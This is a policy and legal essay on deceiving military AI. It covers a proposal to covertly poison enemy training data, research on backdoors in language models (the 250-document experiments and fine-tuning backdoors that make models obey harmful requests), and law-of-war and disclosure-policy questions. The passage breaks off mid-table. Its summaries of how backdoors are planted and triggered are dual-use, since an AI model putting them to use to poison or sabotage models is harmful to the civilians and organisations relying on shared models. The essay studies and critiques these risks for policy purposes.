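Decoy makers can try to keep deceiving targeting algorithms by copying more features of the real equipment. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35, and that a decoy also had to imitate a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", The War Zone reported. But each added feature raises the price. A Gerbera that matched a Shahed's size, sound and heat as well as its radar echo would cost much more than the current model, and as its price approached $50,000, Russia would do better to send another Shahed.

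## The proposal to poison enemy training data, and the law of war

Retraining defeats many decoys, but only if nobody has tampered with the new training data. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the data that opponents such as China and Russia use to build their military AI. Conti wrote it as a graduate student at the Army's legal school, and it gives his own view, not US policy.

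His case has four premises. Poisoning can succeed even against an opponent who guards its data. It would give the United States an advantage, because it takes few resources to carry out and many to detect. US law already allows it, as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. Planners can limit harm to civilians by following the principles of the law of war, even in peacetime, when those principles don't bind them.

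### How a few examples can change a model

The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels on training examples so that they shift the model's weights in the wrong direction. If an attacker relabels 100 of an army's 1,000 pictures of one type of tank as trucks, a model that learned only the most common label would still answer "tank", because 900 pictures still have that label. To change the answer, the attacker would have to relabel more than 500, and somebody would probably notice.

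A backdoor can require far fewer examples. Suppose the attacker adds 50 pictures of tanks with an odd mark on the turret, all labelled as trucks. No clean picture contains the mark, so every picture that does trains the model to associate it with trucks. Another million clean pictures would not contradict that association. This is a simplification, because the model uses the same weights for everything and later training can weaken the association. But the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

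### The 250-document experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained from scratch models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models need more text, so the team trained the largest on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

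The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document began normally, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and repeated every set-up three times, which made 72 models.

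The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

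The pattern held for other behaviours. The team trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

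These results are a limited guide to sabotage. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, whereas a military attacker would want one plausible mistake at the right moment. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more examples. They also put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

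Later results are mixed on whether backdoors survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks after the first stage of training, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive in a large model. A second way of writing the poisoned examples produced a much weaker backdoor.

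*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and poisoning just 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) made it work more than 90% of the time. They then trained the model on clean pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which switched the backdoor off. The two studies differed in both the behaviour planted and the stage at which it was planted, so it is unclear which difference mattered. An attacker who can't see what the target's engineers do next couldn't count on either result.

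### Getting into a closed military dataset

The attacker in these experiments could publish documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them, but most of an army's pictures of enemy tanks are not on the web. Conti proposes using spies. He considers an engineer working secretly for the United States the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. He also suggests gaining access through university laboratories, contractors and data stores.

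To show that such access is realistic, he cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which says that more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay after graduating. This is weak support, because people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories. Those who go home might gain access, but a published proposal to recruit them gives Chinese security services a reason to keep them away from sensitive data. The proposal could also bring suspicion on students who have nothing to do with it.

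If the finding about fixed numbers carries over to images, which Souly and colleagues did not test, it would help a spy, because slipping 250 files into a very large archive is easier than corrupting 1% of it. But military datasets are often small, which makes them easier to inspect. Suppose an archive holds 20,000 pictures, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. They will see about 12 poisoned pictures. If they recognise half of those they see, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.2%. If the pictures look so normal that reviewers recognise only one in ten, the chance rises to 29%.

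Checking web text by hand is nearly hopeless by comparison. The largest model's 260 billion training tokens would fill about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. Someone who read 1,000 of them would have about a one in 600 chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

It is easier to tamper with a military model through the parts that the army didn't make. Kwik notes that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce, which tempts developers to use public data without checking it, hire outside labellers or adapt somebody else's model. Even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for its drones. Hershkovitz (2026) adds in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models. An attacker could therefore influence a classified model without breaking into a classified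 network.

Hershkovitz shows that training data can be poisoned this way, but not that anyone has done it successfully against an army. His four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, changes to Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked network that spreads propaganda where AI developers may collect it, and research on the dosing of a blood thinner. None involves a military system. He repeatedly cites Conti's article for the military consequences, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

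American officials worry that their own systems could be poisoned in the same way. In Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, Jennifer Swanson said that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today", but she was mainly concerned about algorithms that inform battlefield decisions. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), civilian researchers have repeatedly documented hostile content in the data behind widely used models, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Getting hostile content into training data is also much easier than creating a working backdoor, and a model trained on a thousand propaganda articles may still answer correctly.

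It is therefore plausible that an attacker could poison language models trained on public text, as Conti assumes. This is much less certain for a target-recognition model that an army trains on its own pictures.

### What the United States would gain

Conti expects poisoning to help the attacker however the opponent responds. If the opponent searches for the poison, it spends time and money. If it stops trusting its AI, it goes back to slower human decisions. If it keeps using the damaged system, it gets worse results. He says planners should expect poisoning to make mistakes more likely, not to guarantee them.

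His list omits an opponent who finds the poison and secretly exploits it. Suppose the United States has covertly trained an enemy model to ignore vehicles with a certain mark. If the enemy's engineers discover this, they can retrain the model to look for the mark, which would then reveal American vehicles, as the stripes may reveal Russian trucks.

The United States would also struggle to find out whether the poison still worked. Showing the trigger to an enemy sensor in peacetime could reveal it, and an older stolen copy of the model may differ from the one in service. A careful commander would therefore have to plan as if the backdoor had failed. The backdoor might still save some vehicles, but it could hardly provide the decisive advantage that Conti predicts.

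Poisoning enemy data also risks retaliation. Conti says the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on public, commercial and foreign data. He concludes that it should build both attacks and defences, since its opponents are already working on poisoning. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim of an asymmetric advantage. If a few hundred examples are enough, small states can use the method too, and the country that depends most on outside data has the most to lose. He gives no evidence on whether an American campaign would lead others to poison more data.

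### What Title 50 settles

Title 50 defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government openly acknowledging its part. The president must approve it in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Secretly damaging a foreign army's AI fits this definition well, and this is the best supported of Conti's premises.

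Some of his other legal arguments are weaker. He relies on a Pentagon manual that, in his account, permits intelligence units to access or exploit foreign military technology under proper authority, but copying a model to study it is different from sabotaging it. He also cites the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a precedent for covert action with military help. The raid shows that the agencies can work together, but President Obama announced it within hours, whereas the poisoning of training data has to stay secret for years.

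More importantly, Title 50 determines only who in Washington may approve an operation. The state whose laboratory the spies enter can still consider the operation unlawful. Conti does not discuss the international rules against intervening in another country's affairs in peacetime.

### Poison that reaches civilians

Conti wants planners to target only military systems, such as reconnaissance models, and to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. A well-made backdoor might meet those conditions. But he also recommends gradual poisoning, which builds up small distortions to avoid detection. This kind of poisoning has no trigger, so it affects every use of the model. Either way, the opponent controls the model and might reuse it for border surveillance or sell it to another country.

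Poison in public data is even harder to contain. On November 19, 2026, Bresnick and Probasco warned in *The Data Is the Target* that the rise of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian use of data. They mention reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. To mislead Iran by poisoning such a model's training data, the United States would have to poison a product also used by businesses and individuals, many of them American.

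Hershkovitz lists civilian systems that could inherit the same fault. Companies in energy, transport and manufacturing reuse public vision models, and government departments share language software that may sort visa applications and emergency alerts or flag signs of fraud. Operators of a power grid might mistake a poisoned forecast for ordinary drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change, and never look for a culprit.

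A rare trigger reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* never produced the planted output on one set of ordinary prompts, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers on another set without triggers. At 0.06%, a service answering a million such requests a day would give 600 wrong answers a day to people who had nothing to do with the war.

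An American operation that poisoned public data might also corrupt American targeting. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military tools that use the most advanced AI models, warns of misidentified targets, more civilian damage and unintended escalation, even where a person formally remains in control. Conti accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but says that protecting US troops justifies it. He estimates neither the harm nor the benefit, so his claim is more a judgement about priorities than a finding.

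### Lawful ruses and forbidden perfidy

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how armies fight once an armed conflict exists. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Kwik asks in the *International Review of the Red Cross* how these rules apply to people who deceive a military AI system.

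Deception is usually lawful. The treaty permits ruses, which are acts that mislead the enemy without breaking another rule of the law of war. An expert manual on air warfare gives false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as examples. Hiding a tank with a computed pattern is a ruse, just as hiding it under a net is. If the deceived system hits something else, the side using it usually remains responsible, as it would for a bomb that missed because of misdirection.

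Perfidy is different because it abuses protection that the law gives. A soldier commits perfidy if he pretends to be a civilian and then shoots an enemy who has lowered his weapon. Kwik imagines an army that poisons an enemy model so that it labels anyone in sunglasses a civilian, then issues sunglasses to its troops. In another version, the label is "Red Cross personnel".

Kwik leans towards the view that deceiving only a machine is not perfidy, because the rule concerns a human enemy's trust and a machine merely follows its programming. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if a human operator sees the label "civilian" and cancels a strike. Intent may also matter, since an army that deliberately produces a protected label is easier to accuse than one that wanted any label except "soldier" and never learned which one appeared.

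His distinction between machines and people would be difficult to apply. The same sunglasses could be lawful against one drone and unlawful against another, and the soldier wearing them might not know whether anyone was watching the drone's screen. The distinction would also undermine one purpose of the rule. An army that found many "civilian" labels to be false might program its weapons to ignore those labels, and real civilians would then lose protection whether a person or a machine had been deceived. That is a good reason to treat a deliberately chosen protected label as perfidy in both cases.

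Kwik is similarly cautious about calling it human shielding when an army makes a system detect civilians who aren't there, because shielding puts real people in danger. He accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue that it is.

### When deceiving a machine is an attack

The law of war defines an attack as an act of violence. Neither a sticker nor an altered dataset is violent, but since the spread of cyber warfare, lawyers have increasingly looked at an act's effects to decide whether it is an attack. The classification matters because an attacker has the strictest duties. It must verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A side that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against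 military advantage.

Kwik decides who is attacking mainly by what the deceiver wants or can foresee.

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Is the deceiver attacking? |
| --- | --- |
| Strike its owner's forces | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and unlawfully |
| Waste its fire on something else | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
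| Become less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Making the enemy waste its fire is the most disputed of these aims. In the Second World War, the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably they wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy British homes.

Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, a party that interferes with an enemy weapon is responsible as an attacker if it chooses the new target or intends the strikes to be indiscriminate. If it only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, it may breach its duty of care, but the attacker's duties apparently stay with the weapon's owner. The lawyer William Boothby similarly says that a defender doesn't become an attacker through a "parry", which turns violence away without choosing where it lands.

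Kwik goes further and gives the deceiver an attacker's duties whenever the harm is reasonably foreseeable. He reasons that the weapon's owner often cannot detect a computed pattern before the weapon makes its mistake, so the deceiver may be the only person able to protect the civilians nearby. His rule seems better for civilians, although it requires more of an army defending itself than the *Oslo Manual* does.

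Kwik thinks that backdoors are the form of deception most likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver controls when and how the error appears. General poisoning is less likely to count, because the poisoner rarely knows when or where the enemy will use the model. Under his approach, the United States would face the strictest duties in war when it used the narrow trigger that Conti recommends to protect civilians. It might avoid most of those duties by using cruder poison, which is more likely to harm civilians at random. The word "reasonably" limits this problem, since an army can't excuse itself by refusing to consider an obvious danger.

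Proving what the deceiver foresaw would be hard. Kwik suggests inferring it from the backdoor's design. A backdoor that makes the model treat one kind of vehicle as a target when a chosen signal appears is unlikely to be an accident. But usually only the weapon's owner can examine the model, and after a massacre the owner has a strong reason to blame someone else. Conti also warns that an opponent could blame civilian deaths on American interference.

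### A bus instead of a tank

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy tanks near a town. The defenders have interfered with what its model recognises. The drone flies past a tank and hits a bus, killing the passengers.

Long before the strike, the army that sent the drone had to review the weapon and make sure the model was reliable, including against known kinds of interference. When it launched the drone, it had to do everything feasible to confirm that the targets were military and to limit the danger to civilians. It also had to watch for malfunctions and intervene if they endangered people. If its engineers had used unchecked data from the web, or its officers had ignored earlier misses, the army probably failed in these duties even though the enemy had deceived it. Kwik would not blame it for interference it could neither foresee nor identify, such as a sophisticated backdoor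 that passed a careful review.

What the defenders owed depends on what they did and knew:

- **They only hid the tank.** This is normally a lawful ruse, and the strike on the bus remains the other army's attack. The defenders still had to take constant care of civilians, so they should not have hidden the tank in bus traffic.
- **They made the drone see tanks everywhere, to waste its missiles.** In an empty desert, they could expect it to hit rocks. Near a town they could expect it to hit vehicles with people inside. On Kwik's view they were then attacking, and had to weigh the likely deaths and reduce them, for example by using the deception only when the road was clear. Under the *Oslo Manual*, they would probably have had only the lesser duty of care.
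- **They planted a backdoor that made the drone attack buses.** They attacked civilians through the enemy's weapon, which may be a war crime.

One side's violation doesn't release the other from the law, so a court could find that both armies breached their duties to the passengers. If the army that sent the drones saw them firing at buses and launched more, the defenders' crime would not excuse it.

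The timing in Conti's proposal creates a harder case. Suppose the defenders had poisoned the drone's training data two years earlier, in peacetime, only to make the drone less accurate. Kwik would probably find the harm too remote to call the poisoning an attack, and expect the drone's owner to test its weapon. Conti accepts that the law of war did not bind the poisoners when they acted. But the owner might have tested the drone carefully and found no fault. Once the war began, the poisoners would know that a faulty weapon was flying over towns, and they might be the only people who knew why it was faulty. Neither lawyer says whether the poisoners would then have to warn anyone.

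## The US process for disclosing software flaws, applied to AI

A US agency that finds a software flaw has to decide whether to warn the people at risk or keep the flaw secret so that it can use it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs that decision ("equities" are the different agencies' interests in the outcome). Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter doesn't mention AI, so applying it to a model means working out what counts as a flaw and who could fix it.

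### How a review works

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known if the product's maker knows about it or if anyone has published information about it. The rules apply to civilian agencies, the armed forces and their contractors. They cover government, commercial and open-source products as well as industrial control systems. They exclude misconfigured devices, misuse of a product's normal features, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design.

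The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies' experts can't settle a disagreement, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. The board's members come from the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, and the offices that oversee intelligence and the federal budget. The NSA and US Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses the vote can contest the result.

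| Interest | What the board weighs |
| --- | --- |
| Defence | How widely people use and rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm they could do, whether a patch would work and whether users would install it |
| Intelligence, policing and military operations | How useful the flaw is, and whether other methods could achieve the same result |
| Industry | Damage to relations with companies if they learned that the government had known |
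| Other countries | Damage to international relations for the same reason |

Instead of publishing a flaw or staying silent about it, the board can share protective advice without revealing the flaw, inform allied governments in secret, or limit how agencies use the flaw. If the board decides to disclose, the maker should be told within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reconsiders any decision to keep a flaw secret.

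Some flaws never reach the board because sensitive operations or agreements with foreign partners can exempt them from the normal review. The agency then keeps its own record and informs the board's chair. A classified annex contains the details. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* calls such exemptions loopholes.

### The process in 2026

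The VEP still appears to be in force. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title defines it as the process set out in the 2017 charter or any successor, and requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on it to Congress every year. The classified report gives the number of flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. A public appendix gives only the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched.

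The first appendix to become public was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023: 29 new submissions and 10 flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The number of flaws the government reviewed is secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed. No figures for later years appear to be public.

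Thirty-nine disclosures a year is about three for each monthly meeting. AI now finds software flaws much faster than that. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the 2025 total. A board that discusses flaws one by one could not keep up if American agencies' own discoveries grew similarly.

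The White House has responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. It launched on July 14 under an executive order from June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says it collects findings from government and industry and coordinates repairs, but can't order companies to fix anything. Experts cited in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle uses AI to find software flaws, but its public descriptions don't cover ways of deceiving the AI itself.

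### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, is the standard example of the danger of keeping flaws secret. The NSA used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the agency's tools and began leaking them in 2016. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. The WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June then used it to spread between computers around the world.

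The leaks led to demands for openness, and the government published the charter that November, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the British system would "almost certainly" have disclosed a flaw like the one behind WannaCry. According to Bailiwick Express, he said this was because malicious software could use such a flaw to spread by itself.

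Both secrecy and slow patching contributed to the damage from WannaCry. The patch was already two months old when WannaCry struck, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Most of the infected computers in Britain's National Health Service ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Earlier disclosure would have given everyone years to install the patch. If a thief leaked a secret way of deceiving an AI model, there might be no patch to install.

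### How AI weaknesses differ

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for the research centre CSET, identified four ways weaknesses in machine learning tend to differ from ordinary software flaws.

**Patches for AI models are partial.** A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is rarely one faulty line to change. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to make image classifiers more robust, in which the winning model's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and the same kinds of attack still worked more than half the time.

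Later work, including the 2026 comparison of defences by Winter and colleagues, mostly supports them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that poisoning and evasion fall outside the standard public list of software flaws and don't fit the usual patching cycle, though the company sells security products. However, engineers can often fix a model's response to one known attack, as RAND's team did with radar reflectors. Reporting a single attack pattern can therefore lead to a repair, but a different pattern may still work.

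**Many systems stay vulnerable.** Makers may know about a weakness and leave it because fixing it would cost too much or reduce accuracy. OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because it didn't think fixing the bug justified the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. A fix can also create a new problem. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a model but easier to make it detect tanks that aren't there.

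Cost is now a weaker excuse for not fixing a flaw when a short round of further training would be enough, but makers can't rely on such training to work, since it had mixed results on poisoned language models.

**Weaknesses may be specific to one user.** A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner may be fooled by a trick that fails on every other phone. This difference has held up least well. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI, observes that they often affect several models or companies at once. Attacks also transfer between models, and armies and companies adapt the same public models. Lohn and Hoffman are still right that customised models are hard to check. A security team can find a vulnerable copy of Windows by its version number, but two copies of a model that different users have fine-tuned may react differently to the same attack.

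**Published attacks are often unreliable.** Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern on a missile launcher that fails if the detector spots the launcher in even one frame. Like RAND's argument about video, this example can overstate the attacker's difficulty. But Lohn and Hoffman's general point still fits printed patterns seen from the air, such as RAND's patches and the decal that Shrestha and colleagues tested, though infrared patterns have done better.

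Attacks are more reliable when the attacker can send a file or text directly to the model. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between software disclosure and AI security, lists weaknesses that people have exploited in real systems, including some in malware detectors that let malicious files through. The fourth difference therefore applies more to a drone's camera than to a chatbot or an email filter.

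Lohn and Hoffman conclude that whoever finds a weakness should warn users as well as makers. Users can add another sensor, check important results by hand or stop using the system. They also want warnings to include a working example of the attack, so that users can test their own copies of the model. They considered this fairly safe because the attacks were unreliable and often specific to one system. If an attack works well across systems, an adversary could use the example without changing it.

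### The British exemption

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has its own version of the VEP. The National Cyber Security Centre's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* made it public in 2018. GCHQ normally discloses flaws. According to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance, it keeps a flaw secret only when there is a clear and overriding national interest in doing so. But Lohn and Hoffman point out that Britain does not disclose flaws in software that its maker no longer supports or that is "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one flaw brings no security benefit if the software has many others.

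That makes sense for an old industrial controller that obeys anyone who connects to it, because its owner gains little from learning about one more way in. But the same reasoning could exempt almost every image-recognition model, since researchers have known for years how to mislead them.

The exemption also assumes that a warning is useful only if it leads to a repair, but a hospital could respond to one by having a doctor check certain scans, without changing the model. Inherently vulnerable systems can also become more vulnerable. An army that knows printed patches can fool its detector from 30 metres would want to hear about a patch that works from 300 metres.

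The American charter's exclusion for products with no security features by design is similar but narrower. A model whose developers tried to make it robust has some protection, even if weak. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether its exclusion applies to machine learning.

### A pattern that fools one enemy's detector

Suppose a US agency discovers a paint pattern that hides vehicles from a detector used by only one hostile army. US law defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability of information". The detector's failure to spot painted vehicles fits that definition. But the products the charter lists are American government systems, commercial and open-source software, and industrial controls. An enemy's private model may be none of these,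 so the agency could argue that it doesn't have to submit the pattern.

If the board did review the pattern, it would almost certainly keep it secret, because no American company or civilian relies on the detector and only the enemy could repair it.

It is harder to determine whether only the enemy's system has the weakness. The enemy's engineers may have started from a public model, and a pattern computed for their version may also work on others. The agency would have to test the pattern on American military detectors and widely used public ones before concluding that only the enemy was at risk.

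If an American detector proved vulnerable, its engineers could retrain it on pictures of the pattern. Those pictures would have to stay secret too, since anyone who stole them would learn the pattern. The yearly review would also help, because by then the hostile army might have retrained its detector or sold it to a company that uses it for something else.

### An attack on a model that armies and hospitals share

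Suppose the attack also works on a free vision model that several armies have adapted to recognise vehicles and hospitals have adapted to read scans. This case resembles an ordinary software flaw because the product is public, many people depend on it and somebody maintains it. The charter's rules bind contractors too, so an attack that SABER's red team discovered could qualify for review.

The board would first have to decide what counts as a flaw. If the flaw is that altered pictures can fool image models, it has been public for over a decade, and no evasion attack would be new enough for review. If each pattern that fools a model is a separate flaw, a computer could produce thousands in a day, more than the board could review. A workable rule would be to review a method when it defeats defences that people rely on, or when it works on many models without the attacker knowing much about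 them. The charter has no such rule, because the problem rarely comes up with software.

The board would need to tell the model's maintainers first, but they may not know who has downloaded it. The board would also have to reach the companies that sell products built on the model, the hospitals, and the armed forces of the United States and its allies. A painted vehicle can fool a military drone, whereas an attacker targeting a hospital would have to get into its network and alter the scan. The hospital might therefore reasonably decide that protecting its network was enough.

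The maintainers could train a more robust version, but each user who had adapted the old one would have to repeat the work. As a hypothetical example, assume all users face the same risk. If the new version stops half of the attacks and 40% of users adopt it, the total risk falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If 60% of users instead respond to the warning by adding a check that catches 70% of the errors, the risk falls by 42%, with no change to the model. A board that considered only patches would miss this second reduction and underestimate the value of disclosure.

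The charter's middle options work less well for flaws in AI models. Secret warnings could reach allied armies but not most hospitals. Publishing protective advice without the attack might still reveal too much. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a software exploit when he knew only roughly what it was about. If agents can do the same with weaknesses in models, advice to distrust a certain kind of image could be enough for them to find the attack. The board would also have to consider that a public warning would help any hostile army using the same model.

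### A corrupted public dataset

In the last example, an agency discovers that someone has added 250 poisoned pictures to a large public dataset, in which vehicles with a certain mark are labeled "ambulance". A dataset is not an information system in the usual sense, so the agency might conclude it has nothing to report. It could also treat the dataset as a component of every model trained on it, which fits the purpose of the law better.

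In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford working paper, Dempsey and Grotto recommend that ordinary disclosure policies expressly cover training data as well as algorithms and models. Their proposal concerns weaknesses that outside researchers report to organisations, not those that intelligence agencies find and might keep secret.

The warning should go to the dataset's host and everyone who has trained a model on it. The host can delete the 250 pictures within minutes, which is closer to a complete fix than anything available in the other two examples. But deleting them doesn't repair models already trained on them or remove them from old copies of the dataset. The developers of those models would need to know the mark to test for the backdoor, then retrain or withdraw the model. Developers who kept no record of their training data wouldn't know whether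 the warning applied to them.

Publishing the mark would also tell attackers how to trigger the backdoor in every unrepaired model. The charter already covers a similar danger in software, where attackers study a patch to learn what it fixes and then attack computers that don't have it. The host could reduce the danger by privately warning the users it knows of before publication, but it might know of only a few if the dataset is freely downloadable.

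It also matters who planted the pictures. If a foreign service did it, American intelligence might want to watch which models it was trying to reach. If the United States did it, in an operation like the one Conti proposes, a warning would expose the operation. The charter concerns flaws that the government discovers, and it is unclear whether that includes flaws it creates. Even if it does, the exception for sensitive operations might keep such a flaw out of the normal review, in which case the process would offer the least protection against the danger the government knew most about.

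### Proposals for change

There appears to be no official or scholarly proposal to extend the VEP to the weaknesses of AI models. Recent calls to reform it concern the number of software flaws that AI can find. *After the Flood* (2026), an article by Daniel and Jason Healey, argues that this number requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for offensive use. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. The security company Rapid7 also wants the process updated, for much the same reason.

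Other proposals would bring AI under related rules. CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2023 workshop report, recommends that US agencies clarify how AI security fits into their existing regulations. Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from July 2026, includes data poisoning, evasion and model theft in its definition of an AI security vulnerability. The bill would let companies, public bodies and researchers report incidents to NIST confidentially. Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would not require an intelligence agency to reveal a weakness it had found.

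The bill would also require developers of the most capable models to give an NSA centre access to them, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. The centre would have to share relevant security guidance with developers. But the NSA also attacks foreign systems, and the weights would let the centre look for weaknesses as a white-box attacker.

Extending the VEP to AI might not require a new law. Dempsey (2021) argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that cybersecurity policies should be assumed to cover AI, but that governments should say so explicitly because many people won't realise it. The White House could do this for the VEP by issuing a short interpretation that names models and training data as components of an information system. It would also have to decide when an attack is new, and whether a warning is worthwhile when no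 patch exists.

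## When a military gains by keeping an AI weakness secret

Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, described fixing a software flaw and attacking with it as alternatives. Doing both is hard because the maker's patch is public and the enemy can install it too. An army that finds a weakness in image-recognition models may be able to do both. If it trains its own models, it can secretly retrain them against the attack and keep the attack for use on the enemy.

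### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an army discovers a way to make image-recognition models miss vehicles. The attack works on the army's own models, the enemy's, and those that allies and civilians use. The army can either fix its own systems quietly or publish the weakness so that everyone can fix theirs. All numbers in the comparison below are invented for illustration.

- A is the value of using the weakness against the enemy, and q is the chance that it still works when the army tries.
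- r is the chance that a rival uses the same weakness.
- L is the loss to the army's own forces if a rival does so, and C is the loss to allies and civilians.
- f is the share of the weakness that any fix removes.

A quiet fix reduces only the army's own losses:

secrecy = qA − r(1 − f)L − rC

Publication lets everyone apply the fix, including the enemy, so it reduces the value of the weapon as well as all the losses. But it also teaches the attack to rivals who didn't know it, which raises their chance of using it from r to r′:

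disclosure = (1 − f)(qA − r′L − r′C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of secrecy:

f(qA − rC) + (1 − f)(r′ − r)(L + C)

The first part compares what the army loses when the enemy gets the fix with what allies and civilians gain from it. The second part is the extra harm publicity causes through any weakness the fix leaves open. If publication doesn't help the rival, r′ equals r and the second part is zero. Disclosure is then better only when rC exceeds qA, whatever f is. L drops out because the army's own forces get the fix either way.

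Now let A = 100, q = 0.5, r = 0.3, r′ = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 200.

| | 40% fix, secret | 40% fix, published | 90% fix, secret | 90% fix, published |
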